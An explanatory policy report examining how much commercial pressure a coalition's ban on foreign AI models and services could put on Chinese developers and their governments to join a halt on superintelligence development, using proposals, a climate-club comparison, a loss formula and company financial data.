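# How much commercial leverage market exclusion gives over foreign AI developers

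## What market exclusion is and how it could put pressure on a developer

Market exclusion is a ban by a group of countries on AI models and services from developers outside the group. It is part of some plans for an international halt to building superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If only some countries join, the rest may build it anyway. Closing rich markets to companies from countries that stay out is one of the milder ways to put pressure on their governments, since it requires only domestic laws and no sabotage or inspectors abroad.

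The coalition is the group of countries that apply the rule together. In practice, the most important version includes the United States, the European Union and their allies but not China, since most of the strong developers outside that group are Chinese. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, draw nearly the same line between a "G7+" bloc (the G7 and the whole EU, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel) and China, and argue that China's advantages in AI hinge on access to external markets. Their argument is mainly about products other than models, such as connected devices and network equipment, where Chinese factories need foreign buyers to fill their capacity. It applies only loosely to a frontier programme, meaning an effort to train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, because such a programme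 may sell little abroad and may be funded by investors, the profits of another business or a government.

A coalition can also use input denial, which means refusing to sell a developer what it needs to build models, above all advanced chips. Someone else may replace the money a developer loses when it loses customers, but money can only partly make up for a lack of chips, through smuggling, renting computers abroad or spending years building a chip industry at home. Goujon and colleagues report that China's leading model builders have repeatedly named limited computing power as a core constraint on competing with American developers. Market exclusion affects only revenue and leaves that constraint unchanged.

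### How a developer earns money abroad

The simplest source of revenue is a subscription, where a person or an office pays a monthly fee for a chat assistant or a coding tool. Other software companies more often buy access through an API, which lets their programs send text to a model on the developer's servers and get an answer back, usually at a price per unit of text processed. A developer can also license a model to customers, who pay to run it themselves or build it into a product. It can also sell installed systems, where its engineers set up the model on the customer's own machines, and then charge for maintenance. A bank might buy one of these to keep its records in the building.

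A ban would cut off these sources of revenue at different speeds. Subscriptions and API access depend on a live connection and ongoing payments, which pass through companies that coalition governments can regulate. An installed system could keep working after the ban. The developer would keep the money it had already collected but lose the maintenance fees and the next contract.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without going through the developer. Users cannot lose access to it, as Goujon and colleagues point out, and they can run it on their own infrastructure. It would therefore be hard to end the model's use inside the coalition with a ban. A ban would also cost the developer less than the model's popularity suggests, because downloads bring in no revenue. The developer stands to lose only the fraction of users who would rather pay for its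 API than run the model themselves. The number of Western companies using Chinese models is therefore a poor guide to how much Chinese developers earn from them.

The pressure also depends heavily on what else the company does. Specialist labs, such as China's Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are companies whose main business is AI models. A technology group, such as Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, funds its models from other businesses, so it could lose every foreign AI customer and still pay its researchers with revenue from shopping, advertising or games.

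### Proposals that would close markets to outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for closing markets. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum safety standards. Participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also withhold specialized chips and other inputs. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, says that countries that fail to get certified lose "valuable trade relationships".

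Aviation is the model for market exclusion. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it punishes nobody. The US Federal Aviation Administration, however, can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls below ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies, so any country whose airlines want to fly to the big markets has to meet at least some of the standards. In shipping, ports can similarly turn away or detain ships from states that fall short.

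Trager and colleagues expect the same to happen in AI. If most large markets adopted the rule, they write, certification would become "extremely desirable" for any state developing commercial AI technologies. That prediction depends on broad adoption, and their scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds under its own authority for its army or intelligence services. They also concede that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. The aviation comparison is weaker still for a frontier programme. A country that refuses to give up its programme keeps it even if it loses AI customers, whereas lax aviation oversight gives a country almost nothing to offset the loss of its American air routes.

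The most original part of the plan is its method of enforcement. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions themselves a condition of certification, so that a country that keeps buying from outsiders loses its own certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, and each member would rather leave the job to the others. Under this plan, enforcement is the default, and members would need to act together to avoid it. But such an agreement is harder to launch and more fragile, because the exit of one key market could lead others to leave, reducing the agreement to the weaker version or ending it. In support of the trade link, they cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. That study covers treaties in general, so it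 is much weaker evidence about countries that never wanted to sign.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals that ends with its own draft treaty, compares the scheme to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU's internal market. But the AI Act applies to products, so a foreign developer can regain access by changing its product. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from Sanders and Casar, also applies according to what a system can do, and would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy a superintelligent one. Under country certification, a Chinese developer with excellent safety practices would stay shut out until the Chinese government changed its policy. The developer's lost revenue would still have to put pressure on the government, through lobbying, lost tax revenue or official worry about a favoured industry,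 and some of that pressure might never reach it.

According to the review, other states would have a "powerful incentive" to sign such an agreement if states at the forefront of AI, "like the US and China", adopted it. A state that refused would then lose access to the markets of the two countries that matter most. The condition that both countries adopt the agreement would not be met if China were the state refusing to sign.

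*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also relies, more plainly, on input denial backed by general sanctions. This draft treaty comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that argues for a halt. The United States and China would found a coalition whose members would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and that limit. The researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would rule out training another model on that scale. Toward countries outside the coalition, members would start with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. If those failed, members would turn to diplomatic pressure and economic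 sanctions, and then, depending on the danger, to other means of disrupting the work. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, also lists sanctions and asset restrictions.

MIRI's companion post of November 2025, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, calls a ban on AI services from outside countries "one straightforward stick". It says developers outside the treaty could cut corners on safety and monitoring and undercut developers inside it, who would then have an argument for lobbying against membership. A ban would protect the members' own companies from this. It would also make staying outside less attractive, but for that the post relies mainly on denying outsiders chips, and it says many of the problems they pose are moot if they have none.

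The post also gives a reason not to expect much pressure from companies on their governments to join the coalition. MIRI predicts that developers outside the coalition will lobby against joining, because they stand to make huge profits if they get close to superintelligence first. An import ban would take away their sales to coalition customers but not the larger gain from holding the strongest AI in the world, and they would keep lobbying their governments to protect that gain.

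MIRI's plan uses market exclusion to supplement other measures against countries that have few chips and no hope of making good ones. China would be a much harder target because it has a large home market, several frontier developers and a chip industry it is still building, and exclusion would have to provide far more of the pressure.

### The climate club

*Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus's presidential address to the American Economic Association, is the standard reference for economists' formal explanation of why an agreement of this sort might need to penalize outsiders. It addresses the problem of free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, since the climate improves for everyone.

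In his simplest model countries differ only in size. Write γ for the worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, and θ for a country's share of world output. The country suffers the share θ of the damage, so if it looks only to its own interest it sets its carbon price at

θ × γ.

A country with a tenth of world output charges its polluters a tenth of the true cost of their emissions, γ. The average price across countries, weighted by size, is γ times the sum of their squared shares of world output, which is called the Herfindahl index. This index is about 12% for actual national incomes, so uncoordinated countries would on average set a carbon price roughly an eighth of the one that would be best for them jointly.

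Voluntary agreements do surprisingly little to improve on this. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose alone, so quitting becomes more tempting. In the model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and their average price would be one fifth of the efficient level.

Nordhaus proposes changing the payoffs with an external penalty, one drawn from a relationship unconnected with the original problem. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform percentage tariff on imports from nonmembers. Each outsider would then weigh the cost of the carbon price against the cost of the tariff. He calculates that a fairly low tariff draws in most countries as long as the minimum carbon price is about $50 per ton or less. Among other conditions, club members must be able to exclude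 or penalize outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves.

The best theoretical argument for market exclusion is that a small penalty can produce a large coalition, while hardly any coalition holds together without penalties. This argument may not carry over fully, partly because the proposed tariff covers much more trade. The Niskanen Center explains that it would fall on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content, so an outsider would pay on its cars, clothes and steel. Market exclusion is harsher per dollar of trade because it blocks the sale altogether, but it applies only to AI models and services, which are a small share of any large exporter's foreign trade.

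The demand is also far bigger. A country can adopt the club's carbon price of, say, $25 a ton and go on much as before, whereas a government that agreed to the halt would have to give up frontier AI. Nordhaus's result depends on keeping the demand modest relative to the penalty, and nearly the reverse is true here.

Then there is the reward for staying out. A climate holdout saves the cost of cleaner power stations. A holdout from an AI halt keeps working while its rivals stand still, and the more of them join, the better its position becomes. (If superintelligence is as dangerous as the planners think, the holdout shares the danger. But a government that believed this would need little pressure to join.)

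Finally, Nordhaus assumes that countries maximize their national economic welfare, and he expressly leaves out partisan, ideological and short-sighted behaviour. This simplification is sensible for tariffs and power stations but much less safe for a programme that a government wants for its army, its intelligence services or its standing in the world. The logic of the club still holds if the comparison includes a numerical value for those benefits, though that value may be very large.

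### What a ban takes out of a research budget

The loss to a single developer takes five quantities to estimate. Let R be its yearly revenue and c its coalition revenue share, the part of R that comes from customers in coalition countries. Let d be the share of the lost sales that it replaces by selling elsewhere. Let g be its gross margin, the fraction of each dollar of sales left after the direct cost of serving the customer, which for an AI developer is largely the cost of the computers that run the model. And let B be its research budget, the yearly spending on researchers, experiments and training runs. Then

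direct loss as a share of the research budget = R × c × (1 − d) × g / B.

A hypothetical company has revenue of $1 billion, 40% of it from the coalition. A ban removes $400 million of sales, and the company replaces a quarter of that by finding customers elsewhere, which leaves it $300 million short. However, it also saves the costs of serving the customers it lost. At a gross margin of 20%, its lost gross profit is $60 million, or 4% of its $1.5 billion research budget.

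This company spends more on research than it receives from all its customers. Before the ban, its gross profit was $200 million, enough to cover 13% of its research budget, and funders other than its customers were already paying for the rest.

The 4% figure holds only if the company can stop paying to serve lost customers at once. Often it cannot, because it may have bought the servers or rented them on a three-year contract, and must pay for them even if they sit unused. If all of those costs are fixed, every dollar of unreplaced revenue is a dollar less for research, and the loss is the full $300 million, or 20% of B. This is the upper bound on the direct loss, because the company cannot lose more than the missing sales brought in. If half of the serving costs are fixed, the loss is 12%. The actual loss probably starts near the upper bound in the weeks after a ban and falls as contracts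 run out.

The result is sensitive to some of the inputs, as a few variations on the invented case show.

| Change to the invented case | Direct loss, share of B | Upper bound, share of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 20% |
| Coalition share 80% instead of 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Gross margin 60% instead of 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Research budget $500 million | 12% | 60% |
| Research budget $15 billion | 0.4% | 2% |
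| Gross margin −10% (sales below cost) | −2% | 20% |

Even losing the coalition's entire market looks small next to a large research budget, which technology groups usually have. The last row is odd but realistic for a young industry. A developer that sells below cost to win customers would save money by losing them, provided it could get rid of the servers.

When chips are scarce, a developer shut out of a foreign market can use the servers that handled its customers there to train its next model. The formula counts only money, so it probably overstates the harm to research at a developer short of computing power.

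Published figures can also overstate the revenue at risk. Fast-growing developers often report annualized revenue (ARR), which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales rise in equal steps from $10 million in January to $120 million in December, it earns $780 million that year, but its annualized revenue in December is $1.44 billion. Either figure can serve as R, as long as the research budget comes from the same period. The coalition's share of revenue, c, can be overstated too, because companies usually report an "overseas" share that includes customers in places the ban would not cover, such as Brazil, Indonesia or the Gulf. If 60% of sales are overseas and a third of those go to countries outside the coalition, c is 40%.

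### When a loss stops a programme

A smaller budget is not yet a stopped programme. Whoever backs the programme, whether investors, a parent company or a government, has to decide if it is still worth paying for. A programme stops only if

lost gross profit + lost investor funding − state replacement > the value its backers place on staying at the frontier,

with everything counted per year. The left side is the hole that the ban leaves in the programme's finances. The right side is the most that the backers would pay to fill it.

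Lost investor funding should be a separate term because it can be larger than the lost sales. Investors pay for expected growth, and a company that can no longer sell in the richest markets has less growth to offer. Suppose that each year the invented company loses $60 million of gross profit and $500 million of investment, and the state adds $300 million. The annual shortfall is $260 million. Backers would give up the programme if they valued a place at the frontier at $200 million, but would cover the shortfall if they valued it at $1 billion.

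For a private investor, that value is roughly the profit expected later. For a technology group, it also includes the benefit of good models to its other products. For a government, it may include military strength and independence from foreign suppliers, which have no market price. The best available evidence of how much a government values them is what it has already been willing to spend or give up.

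When a government is one of a programme's backers, the more it values the programme, the more it will pay to replace lost revenue. A state that values a frontier programme at $1 billion a year has no reason to let it fail over a $260 million shortfall. Market exclusion then works only if the loss is larger than the state is willing or able to cover, and large economies are seldom unable to cover it. Input denial differs most from market exclusion here, because subsidies cannot directly replace chips that nobody will sell.

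A ban too weak to deter a developer or government from pursuing a frontier programme can still slow the programme by leaving it with less money or time. If progress were simply proportional to spending, which is a crude assumption, a 4% smaller research budget would stretch a year's work by about two weeks, and a 20% cut would stretch it by three months. Such delays could help a coalition that needs time for something else, such as negotiation, but they would not sustain a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up within about six months. Slowing that company would give the coalition more time, but it would still have to decide what to do when the company caught up.

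A ban's leverage also depends on whether it is threatened or already in force. A threat offers the developer a bargain in which it can keep its customers by joining. The threat's force depends on how likely the developer thinks the coalition is to carry it out, so a 4% loss that it considers an even chance affects its plans like a certain loss of 2%. The automatic enforcement that Trager and colleagues suggest would make the threat more credible, since backing down would be harder than carrying on. Once the ban is in force, doubt about the coalition's resolve no longer protects the developer, but the money is already lost and staying outside adds only the continuing loss. The coalition can then offer only readmission, which is worth less each year as the developer finds other buyers and its old customers settle in with a competitor. A long public debate about a ban may weaken it in the same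 way, by giving the developer time to raise money and move its sales elsewhere before the first customer leaves.

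## Where Chinese specialist labs earn their money

The four main Chinese specialist labs depend on foreign customers to very different degrees. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. Z.ai earned about a tenth of its 2025 revenue abroad, but that share has probably risen because its business has changed so much since then. Moonshot AI reportedly began to earn more abroad than at home in early 2026, and DeepSeek's split is unknown. MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more than twice their total revenue on research, so a ban would have little direct effect on that research even where most customers are foreign.

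MiniMax and Z.ai publish accounts because they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Moonshot and DeepSeek do not publish accounts, and the best figures for them are ARR estimates from *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. News summaries from China Money Network and 凤凰网 (*中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*, 2026) give the study's figures for individual companies.

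| Lab | Revenue, first half of 2026 | ARR, mid-2026 (Rhodium) | Revenue share from outside mainland China | Gross margin | Research spending, first half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | $116.6m | $0.8bn | 60.8% (first half of 2026) | 17.9% | $296.9m |
| Z.ai | $142m | $1.6bn | 9.8% (2025) | 26.4% | $317m |
| Moonshot AI | – | $1bn | reportedly over half (early 2026) | – | – |
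| DeepSeek | – | $0.5bn | unknown | about 45% (July 2026, estimate) | – |

### MiniMax

MiniMax sells consumer apps, including the video generator Hailuo AI and the companion chatbot Talkie, and access to its models for companies and developers. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, almost four times the $30.4 million of a year earlier. Customers outside mainland China paid $70.8 million, or 60.8%.

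Overseas sales had made up 71.8% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2025, and 73.1% in the first nine months of that year, according to its listing prospectus. The share then fell because mainland sales grew faster. They rose more than fivefold in a year, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, while overseas sales more than tripled, from $21.9 million to $70.8 million. Overseas customers still supplied 57% of the dollar growth. A ban in mid-2026 would have cost MiniMax a smaller share of its revenue than a ban a year earlier, but more than three times as much money.

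Revenue has also shifted toward API access and other services for businesses, which rose from 30.3% of the total to 63.4%. Consumer app sales grew by only $21.4 million worldwide while overseas revenue grew by $49 million, so unless app sales in mainland China shrank, more than half of the overseas growth must have come from developers and companies. A coalition can easily reach these customers, since most of them pay for a live service and many are businesses that have to follow the law where they operate.

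MiniMax's coalition revenue share is lower than its 60.8% overseas share, but the half-year accounts divide revenue only between the mainland and the rest of the world. Customers in rich countries probably provide most of the overseas revenue, because they can best afford subscriptions and heavy API use. Assuming coalition customers account for between half and nine-tenths of overseas revenue, the coalition share is between about 30% and 55% of MiniMax's total revenue.

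### What a ban would take from MiniMax's research

In the extreme case, a ban removes every overseas sale and MiniMax replaces none of them. Its company-wide gross margin was just under 17.9%, so the $70.8 million of overseas sales brought in about $12.6 million of gross profit. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research in the same six months. The direct loss is therefore

$12.6 million / $296.9 million ≈ 4% of the research budget.

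The upper bound, with no saving on serving costs, is

$70.8 million / $296.9 million ≈ 24%.

With a coalition share of 30–55%, the direct loss falls to 2–4% and the upper bound to 12–21%.

The true figure is probably much nearer the low end. MiniMax attributed more than 90% of its cost of sales in each year from 2022 to 2024 to cloud computing for running its models, and it trains on other companies' computers. According to its prospectus, a single system allocates computing power between training and serving customers. After a ban, MiniMax could therefore move many of the machines that had served foreign customers to research and rent fewer new ones. How far this works depends on whether the machines suit training, since the cheapest chips for running models are not always the best for training them.

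The margin is a weaker point in the calculation, because MiniMax does not report gross margins by region, and overseas customers may be more or less profitable than Chinese ones. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's summary of an October 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI, reports that MiniMax's consumer apps had a gross margin of only 4.7% in the first nine months of 2025, while its API and business services had one of 69.4%. If the 69.4% margin still held and overseas customers mostly bought API access, the loss would be several times larger.

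The 69.4% margin on API and business sales cannot still hold unless the apps are making enormous losses. At that margin, the $73.9 million of API and business revenue in the first half of 2026 would have produced $51 million of gross profit, but the whole company made $20.8 million. If the apps still earned 4.7%, the margin on everything else had fallen to about 25%. Applying 25% to all overseas sales, instead of the lower company-wide margin, raises the direct loss from 4% of research spending to 6%.

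If MiniMax had lost all its customers, including those in China, it would have lost only $20.8 million of gross profit, or 7% of what it spent on research. Investors and lenders pay for nearly all the rest of that research. In one year MiniMax increased its half-yearly research spending by $172.5 million, more than twice its overseas revenue. Since it could find that much new money in a year, it could probably find another $12.6 million, provided the ban did not frighten its investors and lenders.

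This dependence on investors is shrinking, though. In 2023 MiniMax spent more than 13 times its revenue on computing for training alone, but in the first nine months of 2025 it spent 2.7 times its revenue. Overseas revenue equalled 18% of research spending in the first half of 2025 and 24% a year later, while gross profit on overseas sales rose from about 2% of research spending to 4%. If revenue keeps growing faster than research costs, a ban will have more effect on MiniMax each year.

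### Z.ai

Z.ai used to make most of its money by installing models on its clients' own machines. 张's summary lists government bodies, state-owned companies and banks among the buyers, and cites a 2025 project with a city investment group in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance. A Western ban would hardly affect sales to these clients, since they are Chinese institutions.

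Installed systems brought in 84.8% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 13.5% a year later, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Sales of installed systems fell by a fifth, but nearly all of the change in share came from growth in API and other cloud services, whose revenue rose 28-fold, from about $4 million to $123 million. Total revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $142 million.

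Z.ai says its earlier models could not finish a whole task on their own, so clients had to buy a tool and pay engineers to fit it into their systems. Once the models could write and repair large pieces of software, customers were willing to pay per use or subscribe. Some clients with installed systems also moved to the API. Z.ai deliberately cut back its installation business, partly because each installation needs its own delivery and maintenance work, and these costs do not fall much as sales grow.

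With this change, Z.ai gets more of its revenue from live services, which a ban could cut off quickly. But API sales are less profitable, with a gross margin of 24.6% in the first half of 2026, against 37.9% for installed systems. The shift towards them helped pull the company's margin down from 50% to 26.4%, so each dollar of lost sales now takes less money away from research than it would have a year earlier.

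Z.ai's half-year accounts divide revenue by type of service, not by region. Epoch AI, using the company's financial reports, puts the international share of 2025 revenue at 9.8%. Fortune (2026) gives revenue for that year as $106 million, so customers abroad paid roughly $10 million. Installed systems dominated 2025 revenue and API sales made up only 26.3%, so that year's figures are a poor guide to the company now.

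If all of Z.ai's 2025 international revenue came from API sales, foreign customers paid 37% of that year's API revenue (9.8 divided by 26.3). If they paid the same share of the much larger API revenue of early 2026, the overseas share of Z.ai's revenue was roughly 32% in that period. This estimate is too high if some foreign customers bought installed systems in 2025, and too low if sales to foreign software developers have grown faster than sales to Chinese ones.

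With the old share of 9.8%, losing every overseas customer would have cost Z.ai about 1% of its $317 million research spending, with an upper bound of 4%. With the updated share of 32%, the loss would be 3.5%, with an upper bound of 14%. If every API customer were foreign, which is certainly wrong, the loss would be just under 10%, with an upper bound of 39%. These figures include customers outside the coalition, so an actual ban would have a smaller effect.

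Z.ai could not quickly stop paying for the computers. By the end of June it had paid about $185 million in advance, mostly for computing services, up from about $17 million in December. It had spent only about $105 million serving all its customers over the half-year. If a ban came into force, much of the prepayment would already be spent, and the effect on Z.ai would depend on whether it could use the machines for something else.

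If Z.ai lost its foreign customers, it could probably use some of the chips that had served them to help train its models. It mainly answers customers' requests on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, which may be less suitable for the heaviest training runs. However, much of its progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating those attempts requires nearly the same computation as answering customers' requests.

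Z.ai might also fill the gap with other customers. It roughly doubled its average API price in the first eight months of 2026, while usage grew more than fortyfold. Better models explain part of the increase, but Z.ai also mentions a persistent worldwide shortage of computing power, and customers accepted the doubled price, which suggests that demand exceeded what the company could serve. If so, Chinese buyers would take up some of the capacity freed by a ban, and replacement would be well above zero. Those buyers may pay less than foreign ones, though.

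### Moonshot AI and DeepSeek

After launching Kimi K2.5 early in 2026, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reportedly took in more revenue in February than in all of 2025, according to Trivium China's *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US* (2026). Its overseas revenue also reportedly overtook its domestic revenue in the first months of the year. No audited accounts support either claim, and a company raising money has a reason to let such news get out. Both claims are plausible, since programmers everywhere were looking for cheap coding models and MiniMax's audited figures for 2025 show an even higher foreign share of revenue.

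Moonshot is trying to sell in the United States. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) describes a billboard for Kimi in August 2026 on the highway from San Francisco airport into Silicon Valley, among advertisements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. Moonshot also wants a share of what American cloud companies earn from its open-weight models. The licence for Kimi K3, which it released in July, requires any business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Reuters, as cited by 张, reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. A coalition could stop such payments more easily than any others, because they would come from a few very large companies under its own laws.

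If half of Moonshot's $1 billion of ARR came from abroad, losing all foreign sales would cost it $500 million a year in revenue. At margins like those of MiniMax and Z.ai, it would lose roughly $90 million to $130 million in gross profit. This is larger than MiniMax's $12.6 million mainly because it covers a full year at the much higher sales of mid-2026. Moonshot's research budget is not public, so the last step of the formula cannot be calculated.

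Even the size of DeepSeek's revenue is uncertain. Rhodium puts its ARR at $500 million, while Epoch AI's estimate, as summarized by 张, is about $1 billion. Its chat app has around 130 million monthly users, but few people pay for such apps, so the number of users indicates little about how much revenue DeepSeek earns, and even less about where it comes from. Most of what customers spend on running DeepSeek's models goes to other companies that host them. According to China Money Network, DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in September 2026, and a prospectus may eventually break down its revenue by region.

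DeepSeek has a higher gross margin than the other labs. Rhodium estimates that it was about 45% in July, according to 凤凰网, and Epoch AI estimates 70% to 80% for API access to its V4 models alone. At 45%, every $100 million of lost sales would cost DeepSeek $45 million of gross profit, compared with $18 million at MiniMax. Even if all its customers were in coalition countries, DeepSeek would lose between $225 million and $450 million of gross profit a year, depending on which revenue estimate is right.

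DeepSeek also has less to gain from reusing its servers, because a ban would free little extra capacity for research. Epoch AI estimates that it devotes more than 70% of its computing power to training, which leaves less than 30% for serving all its customers, and coalition customers use only part of that. But DeepSeek commits few of its chips to paying customers even though it could sell more access, which shows that current revenue isn't its main concern.

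### Why annualized revenue looks so much larger than the accounts

Rhodium estimates the combined ARR of seven Chinese developers at about $10.7 billion. ByteDance led with $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion and then the specialist labs Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek, which together had about $3.9 billion. Subtracting these figures from the total leaves about $0.4 billion for the seventh, the short-video company Kuaishou. OpenAI's ARR was about $40 billion and Anthropic's about $65 billion, together about ten times the total for the seven Chinese developers. The four specialist labs' combined ARR was less than 4% of the two American companies' total.

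These figures are approximate and come from different months between March and August 2026, which matters in an industry growing this fast. The numbers for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover paid access to models and leave out much of what AI adds to their other businesses. For Z.ai, 凤凰网 gives $1.6 billion in August, while China Money Network gives $1.8 billion, a figure the company disclosed to investors. Epoch AI's report finds the same ratio of about one to ten, but this is not independent confirmation because it gives the same figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Alibaba.

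ARR at both Z.ai and MiniMax is several times the annual revenue implied by their published accounts. Z.ai reported revenue of $142 million for six months, which would be $284 million over a full year, but its ARR was $1.6 billion. MiniMax's accounts imply $233 million a year, compared with an ARR of $0.8 billion.

Growth accounts for nearly all of the difference. Z.ai's ARR of $74 million in January means it took in about $6 million that month. Its ARR of $1.6 billion in August means it took in about $133 million that month, almost as much as in the entire first half of the year. If its monthly revenue had grown at a constant rate between January and August, about 55% a month, it would have earned roughly $145 million from January to June, close to the $142 million shown in its accounts.

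Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is still a forecast, which assumes that a company's best month will repeat eleven times. The term comes from companies that sell yearly subscriptions, whose customers have already promised to pay. Most of Z.ai's customers and many of MiniMax's pay by use, and can switch to a cheaper or better model the following week. Sales could fall short of ARR if a competitor released a stronger model, or far exceed it if growth continued.

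The accounts are the safest basis for estimating the effect of a ban, but a ban would come later, when both revenue and research spending will be higher. If MiniMax does earn $800 million over a year, with the same 60.8% from overseas and the same margin, its overseas sales would be $486 million and the gross profit on them $87 million. If research spending stayed at its early 2026 pace of about $594 million a year, losing all of those sales would cost the company gross profit equal to 15% of its research budget. The upper bound, which counts all the lost revenue, is 82%.

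MiniMax's research spending is unlikely to stay flat, however, since it more than doubled in the year to June 2026. If it doubled again, to about $1.2 billion, the loss would equal 7% of that spending, with an upper bound of 41%. Sales to customers outside the coalition would reduce both figures further. Market exclusion would then slow MiniMax more than it would have in the first half of 2026, but investors would still fund most of its research.

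## Chinese technology groups that pay for AI out of other businesses

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent fund their models mostly with money they earn in China, so a Western ban on their AI sales would hardly affect their budgets. But they also have other businesses in the West, and a rule that shut out the whole company would put far more money at risk than a rule against its AI. This is especially true of ByteDance, which owns the video app TikTok.

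| Group and period | Total revenue | Share earned outside China | AI or cloud revenue | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, July–September 2026 | 271.5bn yuan ($40.5bn) | roughly 10–16%, without cloud (April–June) | 61.0bn yuan from cloud, including 17.9bn from AI products | 50.5bn yuan |
| Tencent, July–September 2026 | 207.3bn yuan ($31bn) | 9% from games alone | part of 63.7bn yuan from payments and business services | 81.4bn yuan |
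| ByteDance, January–June 2026 | about $120bn | over 30% | about $4bn a year (Rhodium's ARR estimate) | not public |

### How the other businesses pay

The transfer is easiest to see at Alibaba, which since mid-2026 has reported its model researchers, its Qwen chat app and its office assistant as a separate segment. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that this segment took in 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter and lost 10.5 billion, so its customers covered only about 30% of its costs. *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) puts the profit of Alibaba's e-commerce businesses in the same quarter at 38.9 billion yuan. The loss and the profit are both adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit before interest, tax and some non-cash charges. If the AI segment lost every customer, including those in China, and its costs stayed the same, its loss would rise to 14.9 billion yuan, still less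 than two-fifths of the e-commerce profit.

Those profits do not cover the data centres as well. Capital spending rose 60% in a year, and after paying for it Alibaba had a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan for the quarter. It sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to help pay for AI, but it could have kept spending without them. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) puts its cash and other liquid investments at 474.5 billion yuan, enough to cover the same outflow every quarter for more than three years, leaving its debts aside. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects spending to peak in 2027 and early 2028 and cash flow to turn positive by the second half of 2028.

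Wu also said in November that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing power. According to 饶, he blamed changing government policies on computing power in China and abroad, and said new export controls made supplies uncertain. Input denial creates this kind of pressure, which has already made a group with plenty of cash reconsider its plans.

Tencent, known for the messaging app WeChat, spends even more. Its results announcement, 腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), reports an operating profit of 59.1 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending that quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, up from 53 billion in the second quarter, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) reports that the third-quarter total was more than six times that of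 a year earlier, though it also includes land, offices and intellectual property.

Much of Tencent's return on AI comes through products that a foreign ban cannot affect. Its advertising revenue grew 19% in a year to 43.0 billion yuan, partly because better models helped it choose which advertisements to show. If a model makes WeChat's advertisements slightly more effective, Tencent earns money from it without selling any AI. Domestic games brought in another 47.6 billion yuan.

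ByteDance is a private company, so its figures come from press reports. It made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, down slightly from a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue was about $120 billion, for a net margin of 16.7%, compared with 26% in 2023 according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). At the 2023 margin, ByteDance would have made $31 billion, about $11 billion more than it did. Part of the
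 difference may come from TikTok's growing shopping business, which may earn less per dollar of revenue than advertising, but AI spending was reportedly the main cause.

ByteDance has also borrowed about $30 billion from banks and may use the money for AI. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company raised its 2026 capital budget by at least a quarter and gave Chinese chips a larger share of it.

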